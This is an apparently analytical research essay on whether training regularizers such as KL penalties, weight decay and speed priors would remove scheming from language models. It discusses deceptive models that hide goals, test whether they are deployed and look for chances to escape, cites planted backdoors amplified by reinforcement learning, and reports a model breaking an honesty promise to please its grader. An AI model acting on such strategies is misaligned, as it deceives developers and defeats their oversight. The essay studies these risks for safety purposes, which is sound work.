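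where E is the average over the model's own responses. The reference is often the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that a model trained only to maximize a learned reward may exploit errors in that reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give a reason that applies even to a perfect reward. Without the penalty, the optimal model gives only the highest-scoring responses and loses the variety of the original.

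To find the optimum, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

−β·KL(π‖π*) + β·log Z

The second term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the optimum is π*. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, in which the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the updated belief. Training only approximates π*, because it stops after finitely many steps and the network may not be able to represent π* exactly.

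### What happens to a rare behaviour

Under π*, the odds of one response against another equal their odds under the reference model multiplied by exp(difference in reward/β). Suppose the reference model shows some behaviour in 1 percent of its responses, and the reward depends only on whether a response shows that behaviour. The table shows how often the behaviour appears under π*.

| Effect on reward | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.001 |
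|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Costs 1 | 0.37% | 0.00005% | practically 0 |
| Costs 0.01 | 0.99% | 0.91% | 0.00005% |
| Gains 0.01 | 1.01% | 1.10% | 99.6% |

A behaviour that doesn't affect the reward stays at 1 percent whatever the value of β. One that lowers the reward by much less than β becomes only slightly rarer. The penalty thus adds to what Carlsmith calls slack. For example, if strategic reasoning lowered the reward by 0.001, its frequency would fall from 1 percent to 0.99 percent at β = 0.1, but to 0.37 percent at β = 0.001.

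A response includes any reasoning the model writes before its answer. If the reference model reasons about deceiving its developers in 1 percent of responses, and these score as well as the others, the optimal policy under the KL penalty also does so in 1 percent of responses. That share would rise if those responses scored better for some unrelated reason.

A KL penalty doesn't distinguish useful behaviour from unwanted behaviour. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which analyses training with imperfect automatic checks, points out that the penalty limits how far a model moves but not in which direction. The penalty guarantees that cheating is rare only if cheating was already rare in the reference model and the KL divergence stays small.

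### Prompts that are absent from training

Training computes the penalty only on the prompts it samples. If none of them contains a particular trigger, the penalty neither preserves the triggered behaviour nor removes it. Training on other prompts can still overwrite the behaviour, as in the experiments on planted behaviour.

The same gap affects useful skills. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove that a model's average reward on an earlier task changes by at most

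B·√(H·K/2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum response length in tokens, and K is the average KL divergence per token on the earlier task's prompts. With rewards between 0 and 1 and responses of up to 1,000 tokens, K must be at most 0.00002 to guarantee a loss of no more than 0.1. A penalty on the new task's prompts does not control K unless the two tasks are similar.

Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence using GRPO, a common method that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In a 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy measured just after each task averaged 59.3 percent without a KL penalty and 58.7 percent with one. By the end of the sequence, average accuracy had fallen to 48.5 percent without the penalty and 52.2 percent with it. The penalty seems to have reduced forgetting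 somewhat in this model, but it did not consistently raise final accuracy across the three model sizes tested.

### Penalties towards the pretrained weights

A regularizer can also pull the weights themselves towards their earlier values. The simplest version adds (μ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖² to the loss, where θ_ref are the pretrained weights. Because an idle weight starts at its pretrained value, this penalty keeps it there. If an L2 penalty of strength λ is added and training uses plain gradient descent, an idle weight instead settles at μ/(λ + μ) of its pretrained value, or half if the two penalties are equally strong.

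Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) instead protects each weight according to its importance for earlier tasks:

½·Σ F_k(θ_k − θ_ref,k)²

F_k, the Fisher information, is the average squared sensitivity of the output's log-probability to weight k. Luo and colleagues derive a penalty of this form from the KL divergence on the earlier task. The divergence and its slope are zero at the old weights, so the divergence is approximately quadratic for small weight changes. Keeping only the terms for individual weights gives the formula above.

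If a weight never affects the output on the earlier task's prompts, its F_k is zero and the EWC penalty doesn't constrain it. EWC therefore doesn't protect a dormant circuit whose trigger is missing from those prompts, while the simple penalty that applies equally to every weight does.

Because F takes a lot of computation to calculate for large models, Luo and colleagues instead penalized changes to the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks. Final accuracy rose to 67.3 percent, compared with 55.9 percent for the next best reinforcement learning method and 56.2 percent when they protected the same number of randomly chosen weights. But if an earlier stage of training had produced an unwanted behaviour, this method might protect that too.

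### On-policy training without a penalty

Reinforcement learning can preserve old abilities even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, with no KL penalty or weight decay. The model learned the new tasks with almost no loss on unrelated benchmarks under GRPO, but reached similar accuracy under supervised fine-tuning only by losing much more of its earlier ability. Weight decay made no significant difference in separate checks.

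Shenfeld and colleagues studied what determines forgetting in a small network that recognized both clothing and handwritten digits. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any digit label of the right parity, and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. The KL divergence from the original network on the new task explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34 to 58 percent. When they chose training labels that minimized this divergence, supervised training forgot even less than reinforcement learning, so the choice of algorithm was not decisive.

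In the language model experiments, KL divergence explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52, and in some cases the model with the larger divergence forgot less. Divergence on the new task is therefore a useful but incomplete predictor of forgetting.

Reinforcement learning stays close to the original model mainly because it is on-policy, meaning it trains on responses the current model has just written. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by training only on the model's own correct responses, without discouraging wrong ones, and found about as little forgetting as with GRPO. A method that discouraged wrong answers but used responses from other models behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

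For example, suppose responses are either right or wrong, the reference model is right half the time, and 1 percent of its right answers show an unwanted behaviour. Discarding the wrong answers leaves a distribution that is always right and still shows the behaviour 1 percent of the time. This distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the reference of any that is always right, and it is the limit of π* as β goes to zero. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that on-policy training converges to the fully correct model closest to the reference under idealized conditions, which neural networks generally don't meet. On-policy training can therefore preserve behaviour that doesn't affect the reward, even without an explicit KL penalty.

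Chen and colleagues tested the KL penalty directly by running GRPO with it (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0) on Llama and Qwen models. Gains on the new task and losses on other tasks were similar in both cases, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. Switching to supervised fine-tuning made a large difference. After training on general knowledge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 38.5 percentage points on other tasks, including two safety tests, with supervised fine-tuning and nothing with GRPO. Models also forgot little with supervised fine-tuning when they wrote new training answers at the start of each pass over the data.

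The losses across the five-task sequence show that on-policy training has limits. In a simple simulation, Chen and colleagues also found that a model trained with reinforcement learning began to forget when the new task was far from what it already did.

Reinforcement learning also changes the model's internal representations less than supervised fine-tuning does. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the activations of the original and trained models on random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a similarity score that is 1 for a perfect match. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, at similar accuracy on the new task. This suggests that reinforcement learning preserves much of the computation unrelated to its task, although we can't tell from the score whether any particular circuit survived.

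### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights were effectively unchanged, versus 6 to 15 percent after supervised fine-tuning. The KL penalty was not the main reason. In a controlled experiment, 69.8 percent of weights stayed the same with the penalty and gradient clipping, which limits the size of updates, and 68.8 percent stayed the same without them.

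These figures depend on numerical precision, because the models store their weights in bfloat16, which rounds away small changes. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in 32-bit precision and got the same performance, but with changes throughout the weights. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a test better suited to bfloat16 and found that 36 to 92 percent of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning.

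A weight can stay unchanged even if the task uses it. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99 percent of weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99 percent had the same bfloat16 value after the step, at a learning rate of 0.000003. A weight of 0.02 must move by about 0.00008 to change its rounded value, which takes about 26 steps in the same direction. Weight decay alone, with λ = 0.1, would take about 13,000 steps.

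Training usually keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, so small updates can add up until they are large enough to survive rounding. Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding therefore reveals an underlying pattern in the updates rather than causing it. Five runs from the same starting model, with different data and methods, changed overlapping sets of weights. The changes tended to fall outside the weights that matter most to each matrix's strongest directions, and the singular values hardly changed. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to adjust a network without removing many of its existing directions.

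### Current use of the penalty

Several reinforcement learning methods published since 2025 leave out the KL penalty. Luo and colleagues cite DAPO and GSPO as examples, whose developers dropped it to help models learn more. Miahi and Belilovsky also leave it out, following recent practice. The penalty was originally meant partly to keep models from exploiting errors in a learned reward. That reason is weaker when an automatic check of the final answer replaces the learned reward, although such checks have errors too. Developers of closed models may use different methods.

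Where the penalty remains, it can be too weak to matter much. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the default penalty weight of β = 0.001 had little effect on how well the reference model could follow or take over the trained model's reasoning. Raising β to 0.1 made the reasoning more predictable to the reference model but lowered the trained model's performance by more than 5 percentage points. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) had already noted that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the KL divergence reaches a chosen limit.

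Without the penalty, the model stays near its starting point mostly because of on-policy training and low learning rates. Many methods also use ratio clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved by a set fraction. Zhu and colleagues show that this limits the KL divergence of each small step even at β = 0. But the limit is relative to a recent version of the model, so small changes can accumulate. Two models trained for a long time on mixed tasks kept 36 and 38 percent of their weights unchanged, compared with 46 to 54 percent for three others from the same starting model. The training data also differed, so the length of training may not be the only cause.

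Dropping the penalty removes the protection it gave to behaviour that lowers the reward, but creates no pressure against behaviour that the reward ignores. Periodically replacing the reference with the current model, as some developers do, has a similar effect. Each round multiplies the odds by another factor of exp(difference in reward/β), so, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) points out, k rounds at strength β have the same optimum as a single run at β/k. A behaviour that lowers the reward by a tenth of β would fall from 1 to 0.91 percent after one round and to 0.37 percent after ten, while a neutral behaviour would stay at 1 percent. In that paper's experiments, however, resets led to better true performance than a single run, so the optimum alone doesn't predict what training produces.

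## Arguments and evidence on strategic reasoning that shares weights with useful skills

The hope that regularizers will prevent scheming depends on four claims: that scheming requires computation a model without hidden motives can skip, that this computation needs its own weights, that those weights don't help in training, and that training is sensitive enough to remove them. The experiments on memorized answers and planted triggers mostly concern the last claim. The other three depend on what scheming consists of, and the evidence about them is more indirect.

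### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith weighs the extra computation that scheming requires against the possibility that schemers have simpler goals. Many different long-term goals would give a model a reason to do well in training, so a schemer's goal can be simple. A model that just wants what training rewards must have that particular goal, which may take more parameters to represent.

To compare a schemer's speed disadvantage with its simplicity advantage, he imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps, which must happen one after another, on each input. He supposes that a schemer needs at least ten steps to get from its goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training, before it starts on the task. That reasoning takes up about 0.1 percent of the computation. He also assumes that representing a concept like honesty takes at most a million parameters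 in a trillion-parameter model, or 0.0001 percent. In percentage terms, the speed disadvantage is a thousand times larger than the simplicity advantage, and he guesses that it matters more.

These percentages measure different resources, so the comparison works only if training penalizes each resource similarly. Weight decay does not, because it ignores the number of steps and acts directly only on the parameters. Carlsmith expects schemers to have a slight advantage in parameters, so weight decay works against them only if the weights for their extra reasoning add more to the penalty than their simpler goal removes.

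Carlsmith calls the calculation initial and hazy. It assumes that a network reasons about strategy before it starts the task, but a network could do both in parallel. A model with some form of memory could also decide once and skip the reasoning afterwards. Written reasoning gives current language models such a memory. If a model writes 30 words about its training situation in a 10,000-word response, strategy takes up 0.3 percent of the text, and the model can refer back to its conclusion with almost no extra computation.

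The estimate also covers only the decision to do well in training. Carlsmith expects that checking for a chance to escape is harder, at least for models only somewhat above human level. He compares it to deciding whether to start a coup in a surveillance state whose police keep trying to trick people into starting one. A schemer that is too cautious gives its developers time to improve their safeguards, while one that spends too much computation on checking does worse at its task.

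### How much slack training leaves

Even so, Carlsmith thinks that scheming's speed disadvantage and simplicity advantage could both easily be too small to matter next to other factors, such as how much room a model gets for written reasoning. Loss measurements give this some support. In experiments by Bergsma and colleagues, the loss of a small language model varied by nearly 0.005 between repeated runs. If scheming raised a loss of 2.81 by 0.1 percent, the increase would be about 0.003, which nobody would notice from the final loss.

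But training adjusts one model in small steps rather than choosing between finished models. At each step, the gradient measures how small changes to the weights would affect the loss. The effect of even a tiny reduction in loss can add up over hundreds of thousands of steps if it always pushes the weights in the same direction. Under AdamW, the effect on a weight depends on its average gradient relative to its gradient noise, not on the size of the reduction.

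A more serious obstacle is that the saving may not come in small steps. If a schemer behaves well because of a ten-step chain of reasoning, weakening the chain slightly saves no time and makes the good behaviour less reliable. The task gradient would then strengthen the chain again, unless training had already given the model another reason to behave well.

### What scheming adds to a planner

A model that writes software for a customer has to plan several steps ahead and predict what a reviewer will accept and what a change might break. The same abilities are enough for a scheming model to work out how to behave in training. Training on ordinary tasks constantly reinforces these abilities, so a regularizer weak enough to preserve the useful skills will also preserve most of what a scheming model needs. Weight decay can remove only what scheming adds, such as the representation of a long-term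 goal and the connections between that goal, the planner and the model's behaviour.

As a toy example, suppose the shared planner has a squared norm of 100, scheming adds 0.1 to it, and training minimizes the penalized loss with λ = 0.001. By the survival condition, a circuit keeps its size only if enlarging it would lower the loss enough to offset the added penalty.

| Computation | Squared norm | Penalty | Fall in loss needed per 1% growth |
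|---|---|---|---|
| Shared planner | 100 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Scheming's addition to it | 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.000001 |
| Scheming with a planner of its own | 100.1 | 0.05005 | 0.001001 |

If scheming can reuse the useful planner, the benefit it needs to persist is about a thousand times smaller than if it needs its own, so almost any slight usefulness in training would be enough. A separate planner would incur a penalty as large as the one on the useful planner, with much less benefit to offset it.

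However, a small addition to the planner decays at the same proportional rate as a large one. If the addition brings no benefit, its weights halve in about 23,000 steps at the illustrative pretraining settings, like any other idle weights, while the planner's own weights keep their size.

Two computations can use the same weights but depend on different combinations of them. In Muşat's two-weight network, both weights were in use, but weight decay still removed the combination that had no effect on the training example. Similarly, the computation that scheming adds to a planner could be spread across the planner's weights and still fade, as long as some change to those weights would remove it without affecting any training output.

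Scheming may require nothing extra in the weights. A model that learned to add single digits can answer 10 + 2 correctly without anything extra in its weights for the new sum. If scheming is what a capable planner does when it has a long-term goal and detects that it is in training, then the goal is the only part that regularization could remove. Even the goal may be useful, because developers train some models on long projects. A lasting drive to finish them would help with ordinary work while also giving the model a reason to avoid modification.

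Sharing weights also exposes the added strategic reasoning to change. It feeds into neurons that ordinary tasks use often, so gradients from those tasks constantly reach it, and gradient noise can overwrite it if nothing consistently supports it. Planted behaviour seems to have faded this way in several experiments, including those in which Huang and colleagues erased one trigger behaviour by training on another.

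### Competition for capacity

Besides incurring a weight penalty, an addition can interfere with useful features. Each layer of a network passes on a limited number of values, which many features have to share. Suppose strategic reasoning runs during training and uses a direction whose cosine similarity with a useful feature's direction is 0.05. When the strategic feature is active at strength 1, it shifts the network's readout of the useful feature by 0.05. With a squared-error loss, this adds ½ · 0.05² = 0.00125 to the loss on each such example, which is 25 times the weight penalty on the addition in the toy case.

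This pressure acts on reasoning that runs during training, so it applies more to a schemer than to a dormant trigger. But training can remove the interference by rotating the strategic feature until the overlap is gone, which leaves the strategy intact. Halving the overlap removes three quarters of the extra loss from interference. A network with more features than dimensions can't make every pair of features perpendicular, so some interference would remain. It is probably smaller in larger models, which have more dimensions. That would fit the results in *Sleeper Agents*, where reasoning about deception made planted behaviour easier to remove only in the smallest models.

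Carlsmith describes a related disadvantage, which is that a model that does its task for the sake of something else might do worse than one whose machinery is devoted to the task. He imagines two equally intelligent people who stack bricks in a desert for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other wants the payment at the end, to spend on making paperclips. He would bet on the first, whose tastes and habits are all about bricks, but he calls this argument speculative and puts little weight on it. He also notes that deception takes work that honesty doesn't, because a murderer has to invent a consistent story about the night of the murder, while an innocent person can just remember it.

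If these disadvantages are real, scheming lowers performance, and the task gradient itself works against it. Weight decay would then matter less than how closely training tracks performance. Developers could also try to increase the performance penalty for the extra reasoning, for example by limiting a model's time.

### A preference for general circuits

One hypothesis is that gradient descent favors general circuits, meaning those that help on many training examples. Suppose the training data contain 100 equally common kinds of problem. A circuit that solves only one kind is reinforced by 1 percent of the examples, and between those examples, weight decay and updates for other problems weaken it. A circuit that solves all 100 kinds is reinforced by every example, so it can eventually replace the narrower circuits even if it is harder to learn.

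The hypothesis and circuit efficiency both offer explanations of grokking. Circuit efficiency attributes it to differences in how much weight circuits need for the same output, while this hypothesis attributes it to differences in how often examples reinforce them. In modular addition, both favour the general circuit, so faster generalization under stronger weight decay isn't evidence for one over the other. One proposed test is to track how many different outputs each neuron contributes to. This number should rise as general circuits replace narrow ones, but a rise wouldn't show that frequent reinforcement was the cause.

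The hypothesis supports arguments both for and against expecting scheming. A planner that works for any goal is about as general as a circuit can be, so the hypothesis predicts that training will build the planning machinery that scheming would use. Reasoning about how to get a high score is also useful in many tasks. However, checking for a chance to escape doesn't help with any ordinary example, so it should get no reinforcement. A direct tendency to do the assigned task is also general, and it requires no reasoning about training.

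### Broad and narrow misalignment

Experiments on emergent misalignment offer some evidence on whether training favours broad traits over narrow ones. A model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can become misaligned on unrelated questions too. A model that wrote insecure code but was otherwise unchanged would fit the same training data, so it is surprising that models learn the broader trait.

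Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to steer training towards a narrow solution. For one model and one domain, they tested 29 learning-rate schedules, according to the paper's abstract. No run behaved better on unrelated questions while reaching a training loss as low as the ordinary run's. The narrow solution may therefore be hard for training to reach, or may fit the data less well.

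They also compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning shifted activations in similar directions on training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts. They could also predict how well the model would behave on particular questions after the narrow fine-tuning from its activations beforehand. Both results suggest that fine-tuning adjusted directions the model already used for many purposes, as the weight-sharing objection predicts.

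These experiments provide little evidence about weight decay, because the researchers varied the learning rate instead. To test whether weight decay favours broad misalignment over narrow misalignment, researchers would have to train broad and narrow solutions to the same task and compare their losses at equal weight norm. If the broad solution had the lower loss, weight decay would favour it. That would not show that weight decay favours misalignment over good behaviour, because the fine-tuning data reward bad behaviour in both cases.

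The broad trait may also be less stable than it seems. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) induced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning and found that models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly when response lengths were equalized. Without that control, a few well-behaved examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately and permanently, but most of the apparent permanence came from differences in response length. The paper also found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature of the change. Emergent misalignment is therefore weak evidence that training settles into a broad solution because it is the most efficient one.

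### When strategic reasoning earns reward

So far, the argument has assumed that strategic reasoning contributes nothing to training performance. In reinforcement learning, it may contribute. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how any trait of a model's responses spreads, using an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 for a response with the trait and 0 otherwise, and let ω be the factor by which one training step changes the response's probability. The average of ω is 1, because the probabilities add up to 1 before and after. The share of responses with the trait therefore changes by

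E[ωs] − E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

Suppose 10 percent of responses contain strategic reasoning, and a training step makes these responses 2 percent more likely on average. Their share rises by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, to 10.2 percent. The equation holds whether or not the reasoning caused the high reward. If the reasoning is uncorrelated with what training reinforces, its share stays the same, which matches the earlier result that a KL penalty leaves neutral behaviour at its original frequency.

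Soubki and colleagues first checked this in a simulation. They gave some responses a trait that had no effect on the reward but was more common among good responses. Training that rewarded only quality made the trait more common. When they instead gave the trait to more of the bad responses, training made it rarer.

They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with prompts that included a hint from the user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint in the tests. When the hints were right 25 percent of the time or less, changing the hint had almost no effect by the end of training. With four options, a hint that is right 25 percent of the time carries no information. Following hints that were more accurate than chance was a shortcut to higher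 reward, so this is an example of a trait that increased reward rather than one that merely accompanied correct answers.

A third experiment tracked features inside a model with 2 billion parameters as it learned to solve arithmetic word problems over only 20 training steps, with a small KL penalty. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally became more active, those that correlated negatively became less active, and five features with almost no correlation stayed close to their starting levels. Soubki and colleagues froze the part of the network that computed the features to keep their measurements comparable. The experiment therefore measured how often responses activated a feature, but could not have detected the removal of the computation behind it.

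### Reasoning about the grader

There is evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen one kind of strategic reasoning. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether models do what they believe is rewarded by their grader, the automated process that scores their responses in training, even when users or developers want something else. In ordinary training, the grader mostly rewards what the developers want, so a model that aims for a high score looks the same as one that aims to be helpful.

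To separate the two, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The first copy's documents said that the grader preferred one style of code and that users preferred the opposite. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. If the first copy uses the style its documents attributed to the grader more than the second copy does, the model gives the grader priority. The method identified the right target in test models that the researchers had trained to please a known party.

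They applied it to several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete a task only by breaking a promise to be honest. At a late stage, the copy given documents saying that the grader rewarded completing the task broke the promise 87 percent of the time, and the copy given documents saying that it rewarded honesty did so 9 percent of the time. At an earlier stage, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The documents seem to have made the models more honest in general, so the gap between the two copies is more informative than either figure alone. Across 14 coding tests, the average priority given to the grader also tended to rise during training.

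Højmark and colleagues also cite a finding by Anthropic that bears more directly on the claim that strategic reasoning doesn't help in training. When Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Fable 5 away from its internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The model therefore uses this representation, and the task gradient should maintain it, at least in the environments where it raises reward. A regularizer that removed it would lower the model's reward.

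The effect does not appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a replication that did not find it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Differences between the models or between their training environments could explain the different results.

### Why general strategies may spread

*Physics of RL*, a post, uses a simplified mathematical model to examine when reward-seeking should take over. In the model, each response comes either from reasoning about reward or from habits specific to its environment. The more successful kind becomes more common, and both improve with practice. Reward-seeking can take over because it scores better at the start or improves faster. But if it is very rare at first, the habits may catch up before it spreads.

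Training in varied environments can make reward-seeking common even if it starts out rare. If reasoning about reward transfers between environments, practice in each one makes it more common in all of them, while a local habit benefits less from training in other environments. In the post's model, enough different environments make reward-seeking dominant no matter how rare it is at the start, provided that it has a skill advantage and transfers well. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including the complete separation between reward-seeking and local skills.

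A commenter objected that the model should include a penalty for each skill, which is where regularization would enter. Suppose that a local habit has a squared norm of 1, and that reasoning about reward has a squared norm of 10, plus 0.2 for connecting it to each environment. With 100 environments, separate habits have a total squared norm of 100, while reward-seeking has 10 + 20 = 30. Weight decay would then favour reward-seeking if it can replace the habits. But if the network still needs every habit to carry out what its reasoning recommends, the total is 130, and weight decay favours the habits alone. Which case applies depends on how much of the skill is in the reasoning, and the general-circuits hypothesis has the same uncertainty.

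In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a framework that aims to replace such assumptions with measurements of which training pressures make a trait more common. They tested it on different training pipelines and models.

Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning made a planted behaviour common, although it had almost never appeared before, because the behaviour earned reward. Weight decay that weakens a strategy without removing it is therefore poor protection if later training rewards that strategy.

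Reward-seeking is not the same as scheming. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants reward for its own sake or as a means to some later goal. In the second case, reasoning about the grader earns reward, so training maintains it, and weight decay may be able to erode only the long-term goal behind it. If the model has stored the conclusion that it should do well in training, it could lose that goal and simply seek reward. Such a model would have no further plan to take power but might still deceive its developers whenever it expected the grader to approve.

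## Proposals to penalize slow, large or dense models in order to avoid deception

Weight decay penalizes large weights, but a scheming model's most obvious disadvantage is the extra reasoning it has to do. Some researchers have therefore considered penalizing computation, so that training prefers models without the time or capacity for a hidden strategy. Much of this work is theoretical, although developers already use some of the penalties for other reasons.

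### What a penalty could count

| Penalty on | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Running time | Steps a program takes on an input |
| Circuit size | All the logic gates needed to compute the answer |
| Circuit depth | The longest chain of gates that must work one after another |
| Nonzero weights | Connections in a network, however strong or weak |
| Length of written reasoning | Words or tokens a model writes before its answer |

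(In this table and the theory below, a circuit is a set of logic gates, not a part of a network's weights.)

These quantities can differ a lot for the same task. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but the depth is seven if they are done one after another and three if the numbers are added in pairs. A program that looks up an answer in a table of a million entries is fast because it reads only one entry, but a circuit for the same table must contain all of them.

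Standard weight decay targets none of the five. If it shrinks a weight from 0.02 to 0.01, the network still has the connection and still performs the multiplication. An ordinary forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) also takes the same time whatever the network computes, because layers that do nothing useful still run in full.

A basic objection is that theorems about the fastest program may not apply to the network that training finds. Theorists call a preference for fast models a speed prior, and usually analyse it as a preference among programs or circuits of different sizes and running times. Deep learning instead adjusts the weights of a network whose size, structure and running time the developers have already fixed.

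The objection is strongest for a single forward pass. Even there, a model that uses some layers for strategy has fewer left for the task, but this matters only if the task needs them. The objection is much weaker for models that reason in writing, because the length of their reasoning varies and training can change it.

### Three programs

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a 2022 post, argues that a preference for programs that are both fast and short would disfavour deception. It compares three simplified programs that all use the same search routine to find actions that serve a goal.

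The fast honest program stores and pursues a goal that closely matches what training rewards. That goal may still lead to bad behaviour in new situations, but the program has no hidden second goal.

The simple deceptive program stores only the simplest possible goal. Every time it runs, it works out that to pursue this goal later it must do well in training, then works out what training rewards and does that.

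The fast deceptive program stores both goals, along with a test for whether it is in deployment. The test could check for something that cannot appear in training, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor yet. Until the program finds it, the program acts on the same goal as the honest program.

The table compares what the programs need in addition to the shared search routine and general knowledge. The numbers are illustrative.

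| Program | Description length | Time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Fast honest | Training goal: 50 bits | Look up goal: 1 step |
| Simple deceptive | Simplest goal 5 + link to training 10 = 15 bits | Apply link 1 + work out strategy and training goal 100 = 101 steps |
| Fast deceptive | Both goals 55 + deployment test 10 = 65 bits | Look up goal 1 + run test 5 = 6 steps |

The fast deceptive program is longer and slower than the honest one, so any penalty on length and time favours the honest program, if only slightly. The simple deceptive program is 35 bits shorter than the honest one but takes 100 more steps. If one bit counts as much as g steps, the honest program has the lower total penalty when 35g is less than 100, or g is below about 2.9.

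The outcome therefore depends on whether storing a fact incurs a larger penalty than working it out again. According to the post, storage is likely to incur the smaller penalty, because a search has to consider several candidates before it finds the right one. Its example is chess programs, where a few years of better heuristics have been worth an exponential increase in computing power, but the post describes this intuition as vague.

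The form of the penalty matters too. In some theoretical work, the penalty is the program's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, so doubling the time counts as much as one extra bit. If the task itself takes 10,000 steps, 100 more steps add only 0.014 to this penalty. The simple deceptive program, which is 35 bits shorter, would then easily have the lower penalty. A penalty proportional to time can reverse the result, but somebody has to choose its strength.

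### The proposed training schedule

The 2022 post proposes implementing this by training a network that can run several times before each action. Developers would first train the network with a small number of runs. If it performed poorly, they would allow slightly more runs and train again, stopping as soon as it performed well.

The honest program should need less time than a deceptive one to solve the same task, since it skips the extra reasoning. Developers who raise the time limit slowly should therefore reach a point where only the honest program can finish.

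Developers have to raise the limit on running time in steps smaller than the difference between the honest and deceptive programs' running times. Suppose the honest program needs 10 runs of the network and the simpler deceptive one needs 11. A limit of 10 admits only the honest program. If the developers raise the limit straight from 9 to 12, both fit, and a preference for simplicity would select the deceptive one. If deception slows the program by 0.1 percent, which is Carlsmith's rough estimate, the deceptive program would need 10.01 runs, and no schedule that adds whole runs could separate the two.

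The schedule also does little to exclude the fast deceptive program, because that program's test may take almost no time. The post relies on the preference for simplicity to exclude it.

### Replies to the three-program comparison

One commenter objected that the comparison treats search as a neutral routine that accepts any goal, when training may produce goals and search methods that depend on each other. The post's author answered that both cases require some minimum amount of machinery, and that the comparison applies to whatever that minimum is. But the author did not expect trained networks to look anything like these programs.

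The same commenter described a model that learns to guard diamonds and is scored on camera footage. If it becomes able to fool the cameras, it may do so, because training rewarded footage that looked good. The author agreed that a speed prior would not prevent this, since the model isn't secretly pursuing another goal. The argument therefore does not cover reward-seeking.

Another commenter argued that a capable model can work out what training rewards with almost no extra computation, because it must understand its environment anyway. The author replied that an honest program could use the same shortcut. For example, a customer service model with the goal of doing whatever people seem to want would quickly infer that they want polite help. A model with the goal of making paperclips would need the further step of working out that helping now serves its goal later. That step may add little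 computation, and the commenter pointed out that a goal like making paperclips may still be simpler to describe.

The argument covers only one route to deception, in which training favors a deceptive model because it is simpler. A model could also acquire a bad goal early in training, before it understands its situation, and later protect that goal. The post sets this case aside, though it says that pressure towards speed would probably make such a goal hard to preserve.

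Memory weakens the argument further because it lets a model reuse conclusions it has already reached. The post accepts that there may be no effective speed prior if a model can carry notes from one training episode to the next, and recommends avoiding such memory. One commenter suggested measuring thinking time per move or per predicted word instead, but this wouldn't stop a model from spreading the computation for one decision over many later actions.

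### Memorization and double descent

Evan Hubinger, who discussed the 2022 post with its author, is more sceptical in *Musings on the Speed Prior*. If the speed penalty is strong enough, the best program is a lookup table of the training answers, which is useless on new inputs.

Less extreme shortcuts also generalize badly. Hubinger imagines training a model to predict spheres bouncing in a box, where most collisions in the training data are between near neighbours. The simplest program checks every pair of spheres for collisions with the same rule. A faster program checks only neighbours, and fails once the spheres have mixed. Hubinger acknowledges that more varied training data would help, because the shortcut would fail during training.

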